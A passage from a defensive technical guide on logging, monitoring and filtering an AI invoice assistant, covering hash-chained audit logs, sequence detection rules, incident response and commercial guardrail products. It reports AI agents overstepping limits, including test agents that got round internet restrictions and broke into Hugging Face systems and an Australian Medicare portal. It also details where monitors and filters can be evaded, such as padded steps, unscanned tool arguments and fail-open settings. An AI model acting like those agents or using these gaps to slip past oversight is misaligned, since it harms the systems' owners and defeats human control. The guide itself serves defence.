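  "policy": "2026-10-28",
  "read_so_far": [
    {"step": 1, "item": "email 5521",
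     "source": "refunds@elsewhere.example", "hash": "9c1e..."},
    {"step": 2, "item": "invoice 1042",
     "source": "document store", "hash": "b402..."}
  ],
  "call": {"tool": "send_email", "to": ["accounts@acme.example"],
           "body": "text-88120", "attachments": []},
  "checks": [
    {"name": "recipient", "decision": "allow",
     "reason": "matches Acme's registered domain"},
    {"name": "outbound filter", "decision": "allow",
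     "reason": "score 0.12, threshold 0.50"},
    {"name": "free text", "decision": "ask",
     "reason": "reply in the assistant's own words"}
  ],
  "approval": {"by": "clerk-04", "time": "2026-11-03T10:21:40Z",
               "content_hash": "77ad..."},
  "result": "accepted by mail service",
  "previous_hash": "51d0...",  "hash": "e7a4..."
}
```

The investigator can open `text-88120`, find the account number, and trace it to email 5521, which came from outside Acme. The recipient rule worked as written, because the reply did go to Acme. The account number got through because no rule compared it with the company's records and the clerk approved the reply. If the record had left out the checks and the approval, the department might have spent days repairing a rule that wasn't broken.

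### A common format: OpenTelemetry

A company whose agents come from several suppliers may have several log formats. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports its activity, has been writing conventions for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers metrics, spans for model calls and agents, and events that can hold the models' inputs and outputs. The invoice assistant's session could be one agent span containing a span for each model call and tool call.

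The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are usable but unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release there (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

Field names can therefore change. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Existing software keeps the older names by default, so two agents in the same company may record the same fact under different names. A detection rule that searches for only one name would miss agents that use the other, without producing an error. The department should pin the version it uses and test its rules after every update. It should also confirm that its software records message texts and tool arguments, and add its own fields for approvals and policy decisions where the conventions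 have none.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

If the clerk asks the assistant what it did, the model generates the answer the same way it generates any other text. An answer such as "I confirmed the refund arrangements with Acme" would be true but useless. The answer might also be false, by mistake or because the fraudster's email contained instructions to hide something.

The harness's log is better evidence, because ordinary software writes it when each call runs. But a tool can do more than it reports to the harness, so an investigator compares the log with other records. The gateway's record shows the request that reached the tool server and the server's reply. The kernel's record shows the programs, files and network connections involved, and the mail service's log shows whether an email left the company.

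Sysdig, a security firm, says that for every action an agent writes in its log, about seven processes, or running programs, appear at the kernel level. The figure comes from Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, an announcement of Sysdig's own product that doesn't describe how the firm measured it. One ordinary shell command can start several programs, so the extra processes aren't necessarily hidden or suspicious. Still, the figure suggests how much detail an agent's log leaves out. Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, calls an agent's own account "useful context, but it's not evidence", and treats a mismatch between the account and the system's records as a reason for an alert.

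To find a mismatch, software has to link the records to each other. The harness can include the session and call numbers in each request to the gateway. Kernel records don't contain those numbers, so the harness should log the process ID of every program it starts. The machines' clocks also have to agree, or the investigator may put events in the wrong order.

### Making changes to the log visible

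An attacker who controls the agent may try to erase the evidence. In an append-only log, the harness can add records but can't change or delete them. The agent's tools should have no access to the log, and the department should store it on a machine that the agent's administrators don't control. Because old records can't be changed, the harness writes separate records for the proposal, the approval and the result. The example above is a result record that repeats the facts from the first two.

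A hash chain makes tampering visible if someone gets around those permissions. Each record includes a hash that depends on the record before it:

> hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the content of record i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If someone changes the recipient in record 48213, the record no longer matches its hash. If they recompute that hash, they break the link to record 48214, and so on to the end of the log.

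An intruder with full control of the log could recompute the entire chain. The department can guard against this by copying the latest hash to a separate system every minute. The intruder could then remove the last minute's records without being detected, but any change to older ones would produce a mismatch with a saved hash. The chain reveals a deletion but can't restore the missing text, so the department also needs a second copy of the log. The chain also doesn't check whether records are true, so if a tool reports a false result, the log will still contain it.

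### Noticing trouble in single events

The simplest detection rules match known patterns in single events, as keyword filters do. Agent Threat Rules is an open collection of more than 400 such rules. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* (2026) reports the project's own recall figures, which vary widely with the set of attacks tested. The rules caught 98.0% of one collection of jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training), 38.5% of a broader collection from the same testing tool, and none of the attacks in PromptInject, an academic set. Every rule had passed its own tests, but paraphrased attacks usually evade detection. The report gives no false-positive rate.

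### Sequences that look harmless step by step

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test got around limits on their internet access, found exposed credentials and spent about two and a half days inside the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which looked like ordinary operations (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*). A rule that examines one action at a time is unlikely to detect such an intrusion.

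Cisco released Project Quarry in October 2026 to address this problem. Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, describes it as a rule language for detecting attacks made up of actions that are harmless on their own. Its rules can combine exact checks, such as the order of two commands, with classifiers that score text. In an example from Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, an agent may read a file of credentials and may send a request to an outside server, but Quarry raises an alert if the request comes within four steps of reading the file.

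Quarry turns each rule into a state machine, a program that moves between a few fixed states as events arrive. In Goodtech's example, reading the credentials would move the machine from "waiting" to "secret read". An outside request within the next four steps would trigger the alert; otherwise the machine would return to "waiting".

An attacker could evade a short window by adding five harmless steps between the two actions, but a longer window flags more honest work. If an agent makes an innocent outside request on 5% of its steps, independently of what it has read, a four-step window gives a false alarm after about 19% of credential reads (1 − 0.95⁴), and a 20-step window after about 64%.

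Quarry can analyse stored logs or running agents, and it returns the events that triggered a rule for a person to check. Antipov notes that it doesn't block all threats by itself, so another component has to act on its results. Cisco has not yet tried it on the real logs of the Hugging Face attack, but its researchers used the published timeline to work out where the rules might have caught the agents. Quarry is a promising way to write rules, but the published accounts don't include a detection rate, a false-positive rate or other evidence of how well the rules work.

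For the invoice assistant, a sequence rule could catch the fraud with bank details. Emails from suppliers often contain account numbers, and so do replies, so neither is suspicious alone. The following is plain pseudocode, not Quarry's own syntax:

```
rule:     copied_bank_details
scope:    one session
first:    read_inbox returns account number N in an email from S,
          and N is not in the company's bank records
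then:     the assistant proposes send_email with N in the body,
          and at least one recipient is not S
decision: hold the email and alert the finance manager
```

| Step | Event | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_inbox` returns the fraudster's email with an unknown account number | Stores the number and the sender |
| 2 | The assistant calls `read_invoice(1042)` | Nothing |
| 3 | The assistant proposes an email to Acme with the same number | Holds the email and sends the alert |

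The rule has no step limit because these sessions are short. It would give a false alarm if someone at Acme sent the company's new account number and the assistant replied to that person and a colleague, though an unexpected change of bank details is worth a phone call anyway. It would miss a number written out in words, or a fraudster who sent the number in one email and the instruction in another, because the assistant starts a new session for each email. To catch the split emails, the rule would have to group events by supplier across sessions. Arcjet, another security firm, links actions across sessions in this way, according to Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents*.

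### Unusual sessions and decoys

The department can also set alerts for unusual behaviour by the assistant, without having to describe an attack beforehand. If the assistant usually opens one or two invoices per email, a session that opens 15 deserves attention. So does a session in which the policy engine refuses five calls in a row. These alerts can reveal a new kind of attack or an honest mistake. But someone who asks about one extra invoice each day could stay within the normal range without triggering an alert.

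*Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a related approach that uses models to judge whole sessions. A small model screens each session, and a stronger one reviews those it flags, with added facts such as the user's role and authorised tasks. Snowflake reports that in a trial on about 12,000 sessions from its engineering staff, the system flagged three people. One flag was correct, as an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by ordinary development work that resembled a search of the network.

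In another trial, on about 6,000 sessions of authorised security testing, the system first flagged every user, then issued no alerts once it considered what they were allowed to do. Context can therefore remove false alarms, but the system might also have missed a tester who misused that authority. In daily use the system flags fewer than 0.2% of about 18,000 sessions, which would be at most 36 a day. Snowflake published no miss rate, although three other models reviewed every session in the trial. Like other judge models, these models are open to prompt injection, in this case through the traces they review. F5's session fingerprints, covered in the next section, also concern whole sessions.

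The department could also plant decoys, such as a fake spreadsheet of negotiated prices in the document store or a fake mail password in the sandbox. No legitimate task needs either, so any attempt to use them should raise an alert. Acalvio, a security firm, sells decoy credentials, data and MCP servers for this purpose. SecurityInfoWatch reports the firm's claim that the decoys give early warning of hijacked agents, but includes no measured detection or false-alarm rate.

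False alarms should be rare if the department excludes backup and search software, which may open every file. The fake password must not give access to anything real. Decoys catch only an agent that searches for something to steal, so they would miss the fraud with bank details, which doesn't involve opening one.

### The Medicare portal: 12 weeks from breach to notice

OpenAI had records of one of its agents breaking into a government website, but apparently didn't find them until weeks later. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), someone asked the agent to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, describes the agent as an internal one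 without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past evaluation and training runs, so the agent was probably running in one of those, not working for a customer.

The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or credentials.

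| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

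For 12 weeks, Services Australia didn't know about a flaw that anyone else could have found and used. If it had deleted its server logs after 60 days, it couldn't have checked OpenAI's account of what the agent did. The delay also became a political problem. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

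Better detection would have shortened only the first 54 days. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to send a warning, and its email went unread for almost 36 hours because it was sent to a public inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after that email.

### What to do when an alert arrives

The accounts department should write its response down before it needs one, with a named person for each step:

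1. Stop the session. The person on duty uses a control in the harness, because a message to the model may not work. The harness ends the loop and every program it started, and holds any queued emails. It freezes the sandbox instead of deleting it, since the files inside may be evidence. It also stops other sessions that have read the same hostile email.
2. Revoke credentials. An administrator disables the assistant's identity, cancels its tokens, and then tries an old token to confirm that the mail service rejects it.
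3. Preserve the trace. Someone copies the harness, gateway, mail and kernel records to separate storage and switches off automatic deletion for them.
4. Undo what can be undone. The department restores deleted files and removes any notes the session saved, which could carry the planted instruction into a later one. It can't recall the email to Acme, but it can phone Acme on a number from its own records and ask it not to pay.
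5. Notify everyone affected. That may include other suppliers who received false details, the bank, insurers and regulators. Under EU data protection law, a company must normally report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

The steps can overlap. If Acme may be about to make a payment, the phone call shouldn't wait for someone to copy the logs. The department can also send the first notice before it finishes investigating, as long as the notice separates what the department knows from what it suspects. The notice should go to a person who confirms receiving it.

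Before restarting the assistant, the department should search older traces for the same sender and account number. It can then add the missing rule and test it on the recorded session to confirm that the rule would have held the email.

### Privacy, retention and the EU AI Act

A complete trace contains copies of suppliers' emails, invoices and bank details, so the log can become as valuable to a thief as the mailbox. The department can store the full texts separately, where only investigators may open them, and keep references and hashes in the main log, as in the example record. Monitoring software can often work with less than the full trace. Snowflake, for example, removes access keys and user identities before its models review a session.

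Redacting account numbers would disable the rule on copied bank details. The harness can instead replace each number with a keyed hash, a code computed with a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so the rule can still find matches. An ordinary hash would offer little protection, because someone could compute the hash of every possible account number and compare.

The department also has to decide how long to keep its records. Deleting them early destroys evidence of harm that nobody has noticed yet, while keeping them longer leaves more private data to steal. For instance, it could keep the full texts for six months and the main log for two years. Deleting a text doesn't break the hash chain if the chain covers only the text's hash. That hash should be keyed, because otherwise someone could use it to confirm a guess at what a short text contained.

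The EU AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. For most of these systems, the Act specifies the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, but not the exact fields. A log could therefore satisfy the Act but lack the approval or policy version that an investigator needs.

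These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An assistant that only answers questions about invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the department's reason for keeping a trace is that it may have to explain an email like the one to Acme.

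## How CalypsoAI's product, now F5 AI Guardrails, enforces policy on agents

The accounts department could build its filters and session records itself or buy them. CalypsoAI, a Dublin company founded in 2018, sold software that checks the text going into and out of language models. In September 2025 F5, an American company whose products deliver and protect web applications, announced that it would buy CalypsoAI and expected to complete the purchase that month. McCann FitzGerald, CalypsoAI's Irish law firm, gives the price as $180 million.

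In January, F5 (2026) announced the general availability of two products. AI Guardrails checks text while an application is running, and AI Red Team attacks the application to find weaknesses. In February, F5 removed the CalypsoAI name from the product and renamed "scanners" to "guardrails", according to its release note *Feb 18, 2026*. F5 now calls a single detection rule a guardrail, though many guides from other companies still call it a scanner.

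AI Guardrails is mainly a filter for text. F5 says it can also block an agent's tool calls, but its published guides explain that part much less clearly.

### Rules, packages and projects

F5's *Glossary* lists three kinds of rule that customers can write:

| Kind of rule | How it works | Example for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Looks for exact words | The price spreadsheet's file name |
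| Regular expression | Looks for a pattern of characters | A bank account number |
| GenAI | A language model compares the text with a plain-language description | "Text that reveals what we pay another supplier" |

F5 also supplies packages of related rules. Red Hat's *Secure Model Inference with F5 AI Guardrails*, a guide to installing the product, describes packages for prompt injection, personal data, restricted topics and practices that the EU AI Act prohibits. The personal-data package checks prompts and responses, but the prompt-injection package checks only prompts. Each rule can block the text, redact the sensitive part, or run in what F5 calls audit mode, which lets everything through and records what the rule found.

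A project determines which rules apply to an application and who can see its data. F5's *Create a project* lists several project types, including one for agents. According to TrueFoundry, whose gateway works with F5's product, using a project's own access token applies the rules enabled on that project, while using a global token applies the globally available ones. If the invoice assistant used a global token by mistake, the rule about suppliers' prices might never run.

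Customers can compare versions of a rule, run different versions in different projects and return to an earlier one (F5, *Custom Scanner Versioning*). In May, F5 updated the model behind its GenAI rules, claiming up to 4% higher detection accuracy, but left keyword and regular-expression rules unchanged (F5 release note, *May 21, 2026*). Customers had to activate the new versions of their own GenAI rules. The accounts department should test the new versions on its recorded emails before activating them, as with any change of detector.

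### Who enforces the verdict

An application can connect to AI Guardrails in two ways. In the first, F5's platform sits between the application and the model provider, as F5's release note *June 17, 2026* describes. The application sends its model requests to F5, which checks them and forwards those that pass, so F5 can block a forbidden prompt itself.

In the second, the harness or a gateway sends the text to F5's scan interface, receives a verdict, and contacts the model separately. F5's *Scan streaming* explains that the interface returns an outcome, such as "cleared", and an ID for the scan. The caller usually has to act on this outcome, so a harness that ignores it has no protection. The exception is a mode that scans a model's response as it arrives, in which F5 withholds the blocked text and ends the stream.

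According to F5's release note *March 30, 2026*, when a rule in block mode finds a violation, the scan interface returns "blocked" only if the caller has set the `flagOnly` parameter to false. Otherwise it returns "flagged". If a developer omits the parameter, code that stops only on "blocked" would let the forbidden text through.

### One email, from scan to verdict

Suppose the invoice assistant calls its model through TrueFoundry's gateway, which uses F5's scan interface. The `read_inbox` tool has just returned a supplier's email.

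1. The harness adds the email to the prompt and sends the prompt to the gateway.
2. The gateway sends the prompt to F5 with the project's token.
3. F5 runs the project's rules and returns a verdict.
4. If the verdict is "blocked", the gateway returns an error to the harness and the model never receives the email. If the rules clear the text, the gateway forwards it.
5. If a rule has redacted an account number, the gateway can forward the redacted version. For this, the administrator must choose TrueFoundry's "Mutate" operation, because "Validate" can block text but can't change it.
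6. The gateway can scan the model's response in the same way before returning it to the harness.

After a block, the harness has to remove the email or end the session. If it retried, the same email would still be in the prompt and F5 would probably block it again.

The scan itself can also fail, for example because F5's service takes too long to answer. The gateway's settings then decide what happens. MuleSoft, which makes another gateway that works with F5, offers a similar choice:

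| Gateway and setting | A rule in block mode finds a violation | The scan fails |
|---|---|---|
| TrueFoundry, Enforce | Block | Block |
| TrueFoundry, Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let through and log |
| TrueFoundry, Audit | Let through and log | Let through and log |
| MuleSoft, fail closed (default) | Block | Block |
| MuleSoft, fail open | Block | Let through |

MuleSoft's gateway also applies the chosen failure setting when F5 responds without a verdict, so a missing verdict doesn't count as permission. A harness that calls the scan interface directly has neither gateway's settings, so its developer has to write the code that handles failed scans and missing verdicts.

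F5 and TrueFoundry each have an audit mode. The gateway blocks the email only if the rule is in block mode and the gateway is set to enforce the verdict. A department that starts cautiously, with both in audit mode, has to change both before any email is blocked.

### Text that arrives after the check

F5's *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) claims that AI Guardrails inspects retrieved text and detects planted instructions before they can influence the model. Whether it can depends on where the customer installs it. In Red Hat's example, a chatbot for a financial firm, F5's software checks the user's question and passes it to the chatbot's own software, which retrieves documents and adds them to the prompt. An instruction planted in one of those documents would reach the model unscanned, although F5's software would still scan the answer.

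The invoice assistant can avoid this gap by placing the check between the harness and the model, since every email passes that point.

### What F5 shows about tool calls

F5 advertises that AI Guardrails can "audit and block unauthorized tool calls and agent actions", but the product page doesn't explain how. *Securing Agentic AI* says the product validates "tool-related requests" and constrains reasoning that could lead to unsafe use of tools. It also claims the product can detect passwords and tokens in the agent's reasoning before a tool runs. These are mostly checks on text, and they don't amount to a policy engine that compares an email's recipient with the supplier list.

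A text filter could still stop an action. A tool call is part of the model's response, so if F5 blocks the response, the harness has no call to run. But the scan has to cover responses, and F5 scans only prompts by default. For an agent that can only send text back to the model, this might be enough. For the invoice assistant it comes too late:

1. The model's response contains a call to `send_email` with Birch's prices in the body.
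2. The harness runs the call, and the email goes out.
3. The harness adds the call and its result to the next prompt.
4. F5 scans that prompt and may find the prices.

F5's release note *July 28, 2026* announced that customers can now scan responses as well as prompts. Red Hat's guide already describes response scanning, so the announcement may concern a new setting more than a new ability. F5 recommends scanning responses only where needed, because it adds delay and uses more tokens. It also warns that its published efficacy figures cover only prompts. The department would need to scan every response that could contain an email.

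F5's scanning guide does not specify whether the scan covers a tool call's arguments or only the model's ordinary text. The guide to fingerprints and the release note that introduced them explain how to view tool calls but not how to block them.

The department can test this harmlessly. It writes a keyword rule that blocks the made-up word "zephyr4471", then asks the assistant to join "zephyr" and "4471" and save the result with `create_draft`, so that the full word first appears in the model's response. If the draft appears, F5 hasn't blocked the call in time. If F5 blocks the response, someone should check that the word was only in the call's arguments, since the model may also have written it in an ordinary message.

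Even if the test succeeded, F5's GenAI rules would still rely on a model's judgement. A rule could look for "an email to someone other than the supplier", but the model would need to know the supplier's address. The Rego policy described earlier gets that address from the supplier database and checks that the recipient's address matches it exactly.

### The AI Gateway and its tool lists

F5 also sells AI Gateway, which combines AI Guardrails with one gateway for model traffic and another for MCP. F5 makes more specific claims about how this product controls actions. It says a central registry lists the customer's MCP servers, administrators can allow or deny individual tools for particular users and agents, and the gateway records every tool call.

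Such a gateway could let the invoice assistant call `send_payment_date` but block calls to `delete_email`, however an attacker worded the instructions. F5's product page describes lists of tools, but not rules about their arguments, such as an email's recipient. The department should ask F5 whether the gateway can check recipients. If it can't, the department should keep its own policy engine.

As with any gateway, calls to a local tool server won't pass through F5's gateway unless the department routes them there. F5 says the gateway's guardrails fail closed, but a buyer should confirm that the tool lists also fail closed.

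### Sessions and fingerprints

In March 2026, F5 added a record of each agent session, which it calls a fingerprint. The fingerprint shows the session's messages, model responses, tool calls and triggered rules in parallel lanes, according to F5's release note *March 3, 2026*. An investigator can select a tool call to see its instructions and result, or follow a task as one agent hands it to another. At first, fingerprints worked only with connections compatible with OpenAI's Chat Completions interface. F5 later extended them to Anthropic's models, including Claude Code, according to its release note *April 16, 2026*.

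F5's *Generate fingerprints for analysis* explains how to set up fingerprinting for Claude Code. The customer creates an agentic project, sends the agent's model traffic to F5's address, and adds a session ID to a header on each request. A session can involve many requests, and F5 uses the ID to link them. The finished fingerprint includes the full system prompt, the user's messages, the steps leading to each tool call, and a timeline of commands and web searches.

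Each session needs a unique ID. F5's example stores the ID in an environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start. Starting a second session without changing the ID could mix both sessions together in one fingerprint. The invoice assistant's harness should generate a new ID for each supplier's email and record the same ID in its own trace.

In this set-up, F5 appears to record tool calls only from the model traffic. The model proposes a call, and the harness later sends back the result. A fingerprint therefore contains the results the harness sent to the model, including any false result from a faulty tool. It might lack the result of the final call if the session ended before the next request to the model. An investigator would need the mail service's log to confirm that an email went out.

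### From a successful attack to a new rule

AI Red Team sends attacks to a model or application and reports which ones work. A campaign can take 30 minutes to several hours and adds to the customer's model costs, according to F5's *AI Runtime*. Some attacks come from a collection that F5 updates monthly with more than 10,000 prompts. In others, a model adjusts its approach over several turns. A technique added in April, which is relevant to the invoice assistant, hides a fake conversation in outside text. The conversation begins with a harmless subject and gradually moves to a malicious instruction.

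AI Remediate, which F5 (2026) announced in March, turns these findings into rules. F5's example is a shipping company whose booking assistant might tell users how to evade sanctions inspections. AI Red Team finds prompts that produce such advice, and AI Remediate generates rules to block them. According to F5, it then tests the rules against the original attacks and adjusts the rules, and a person must approve them before AI Guardrails uses them.

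AI Remediate evaluates a package of rules by its F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the rules flag. The standard formula is:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the department tests a new package on 100 attacks and 900 harmless emails. The package flags 90 of the attacks and 30 of the harmless emails:

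- Precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 30) = 0.75
- Recall = 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90
- F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

F5's glossary explains a high F1 score as few missed attacks and few false alarms. But the score also falls when attacks are rare, because most alerts are then false, as in the earlier example of a large company. With 10 attacks among 10,000 emails, this package's F1 score would drop to about 0.05 with the same rules. A buyer should therefore ask for the numbers of missed attacks and false alarms, and the mix of emails in the test.

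Rules that AI Remediate derived from the original attacks are also more likely to catch those attacks than new ones. For a harder test, the department can hold back some successful attacks, generate the rules from the rest, and count how many of the held-back attacks the rules catch.

Some findings need a different fix. For example, if AI Red Team gets the assistant to send Acme a fraudster's bank details, the earlier rule on copied bank details would help the department more than another text filter.

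### The product in front of the invoice assistant

The table assumes that the department routes all the assistant's model traffic through AI Guardrails, turns on response scanning, and connects its tools through F5's MCP gateway. It also assumes that F5's claims are correct and that the scan covers tool arguments, which the department would have to test.

| Event | What F5's products could do | What the department still needs |
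|---|---|---|
| A supplier's email asks for the price spreadsheet | Block the email before the model reads it | No access to the spreadsheet, in case the rule misses the attack |
| The model tries to delete an email | Refuse the tool | Mail permissions that don't allow deletion |
| The model addresses a reply to a stranger | Perhaps flag the text | An exact rule on recipients |
| A reply to Acme contains Birch's account number | Recognise an account number | A check on whose number it is |
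| A reply gives Acme false bank details | Flag the details and record the session | A comparison with company records, or a clerk |
| A file converter contacts an outside website | Nothing, if the connection bypasses F5 | A sandbox with egress control |

The department would also give F5's software a copy of suppliers' emails and bank details. The department can use F5's online service or run the software itself. MuleSoft recommends running it yourself for companies that can't let prompts leave their own systems. Red Hat recommends three machines with graphics processors, each with at least 24 GB of memory, for a self-hosted installation that includes AI Red Team.

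The department shouldn't rely on F5's dashboard alone to confirm that a block works. In the spring, F5 fixed a fault that made the dashboard show prompts as blocked when they had gone through. F5's release note *August 19, 2026* reports a fix for logs that recorded a block but marked the prompt as passed. F5's release note *July 9, 2026* lists a more serious fault, in which saved rule changes sometimes took effect late or not at all. After each rule change, someone in the department should have the assistant try to send a forbidden phrase to a test mailbox, then check that nothing arrives.

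## What other security firms sell for agents

F5's main product checks text on its way to and from a model. Other firms attach their checks to an agent's tools, its code or the machine it runs on. Customers of the same product can get different protection depending on how they connect it.

### Text-scanning services

Check Point (2026) sells a text-scanning service called AI Guardrails, formerly Lakera Guard. The harness sends the conversation to the service, which returns a verdict. According to Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations*, the service can scan the user's request, the model's text, tool calls, tool results and tool descriptions. It never scans the developer's standing instructions, which it treats as trusted.

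On each request, the service scans only the latest exchange of messages. If the harness calls it just once, after the invoice assistant has finished replying to Acme, the service scans the last tool result and the assistant's closing message. It doesn't scan the `send_email` call, which has already run by then. The harness therefore has to call the service at every step, before each tool runs and before the model receives each result.

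Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense* describes Dangerous Deviation, a detector still in beta that flags a tool call only if the action is dangerous and nothing in the user's or developer's messages justifies it. Dangerous actions are those that leak data, widen someone's access or destroy something. Instructions in a tool result never count as justification, so if a supplier's message asks the agent to email the price spreadsheet, the detector should flag that email. It would probably miss a reply with false bank details, because misleading a supplier isn't one of the listed dangers.

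Detection also depends on how the developer labels the text. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint* advises developers to pass reference documents as additional user messages. If a developer passed supplier emails this way, a fraudster's instruction could count as justification, because the detector treats user messages as trusted. The emails should go in as tool results.

The harness has to act on the verdict, as with F5's scan interface. In Detect mode, which is meant for trials, the main `flagged` field is always false, even when the detectors find something.

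Connecting through a gateway can reduce coverage. Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard* describes a plug-in for an open-source gateway that scans only prompts by default and never sends tool-call arguments to Lakera's service, so a model response that contains only a tool call passes unscanned. When the plug-in blocks a prompt, it returns "Request blocked by Lakera Guard" in what looks like an ordinary model reply. A harness that emails the model's final message to the supplier could send that sentence to Acme.

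Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS MCP server provides a scanner as one more tool for the agent, so a scan happens only if the model calls it. The company's *Understanding the Prisma AIRS MCP Server* includes a sample prompt that instructs the model to scan the user's request and its final answer. The invoice assistant would read its emails and send its replies between those two scans, so the scans would miss both. It's safer for the harness to call Palo Alto's scanning interface directly.

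### Gateways for tools

In March 2026, AWS made a policy engine generally available in AgentCore, its platform for running agents, according to the company's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts each tool call and checks it against rules in Cedar, the policy language described earlier. A rule can also use a detector's score, for example to forbid a call when a content filter's score is above 0.7.

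It is easy to make small errors in such rules. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, an example limits refunds to "$500 or less", but its code permits only amounts below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to try a rule without enforcing it. AWS counts the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed, which shows how much current work it would interrupt. The whole engine also has a log-only setting, which overrides the settings on individual rules. If the accounts department turned on its recipient rule but left the engine in log-only mode, the gateway would not block any requests.

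Some independent gateways tighten restrictions while an agent is working. Archestra's *AI Tool Guardrails* describes rules that become stricter once an agent has read untrusted data and stay strict if it passes work to another agent. These rules resemble FIDES but apply to the whole conversation instead of individual values. Runlayer has a setting that, after a single block, refuses every later tool call in the session. If the invoice assistant worked through the inbox in one session, one false alarm would leave all the remaining suppliers without a reply.

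### Finding agents across a company

Security teams may not know which agents employees have set up. Agent Security Index's *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026* (2026) compares 23 products and finds that most look for agents, monitor them and block unsafe actions.

Products can usually find more agents than they can block. Microsoft says its Defender security software can discover more than 20 kinds of agent on Windows and Mac computers, but it initially blocks harmful actions by only two, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Agent 365, which Microsoft (2026) released in May for managing a company's agents, has a similar gap. According to a copy of a Microsoft release note on Devicebase, it provides detection and alerts for agents that use its software kit, and adds blocking for those that go through its tool gateway.

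Zenity and Noma, the firm that found ForcedLeak, sell this kind of control independently of the large cloud companies. Agent Security Index lists Noma's product as a suite for discovery, attack testing and protection of running agents, and Zenity's as one that checks each action in real time.

Zenity, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft's own Defender can all check agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making custom agents. They use the same connection, which Microsoft describes in preview documentation:

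1. The agent chooses a tool, and Copilot Studio contacts the security product before running it.
2. Copilot Studio sends the user's latest message, recent chat history, earlier tool results, and the proposed call with its arguments.
3. The product answers "allow" or "block".
4. If the product returns an error or takes more than a second, an error setting decides what happens. By default, it lets the agent continue.

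Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when the security product doesn't answer in time. It says administrators can choose to block the tool, but a later note says the tool runs anyway after one second. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* says that Copilot Studio follows the administrator's choice. A company could check which is correct by connecting a test service that waits two seconds before answering.

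The security products also analyse different parts of what they receive. CrowdStrike analyses only the tool's name and arguments. It could recognise an account number in a `send_email` call, but it wouldn't compare the number with the supplier's email. Zenity says it analyses the wider context, including earlier tool results, so it could in principle find out where the number came from. If a CrowdStrike rule is set to redact the number, the email still goes out unchanged and CrowdStrike only reports it, because the connection accepts only "allow" or "block" as an answer.

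### Checks inside the agent's code

Arcjet, which also links actions across sessions, puts its checks in the application that runs the agent. According to Help Net Security, its rules are written in Rego and can restrict an email tool's recipients and attachments or cap a refund. Arcjet returns a decision before the action runs, and the application can then stop the action, ask a person or return an explanation to the model.

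Arcjet can collect records from an agent without any change to its code, but it can block an action only if the application waits for Arcjet's decision and enforces it. A company that hasn't added this step could have complete records of an agent that Arcjet can't stop.

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit also runs inside the agent's process. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* lists several weaknesses. If nobody loads any policies, the toolkit allows every action, though its dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". It checks each action separately, so if an agent is permitted to read a customer list and to post to a public channel, the toolkit would let it post the list there. Its log records whether it allowed an email but doesn't confirm that the email arrived. For the invoice assistant, developers should turn on strict mode, which refuses any action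 that isn't explicitly permitted.

### Products for laptops and servers

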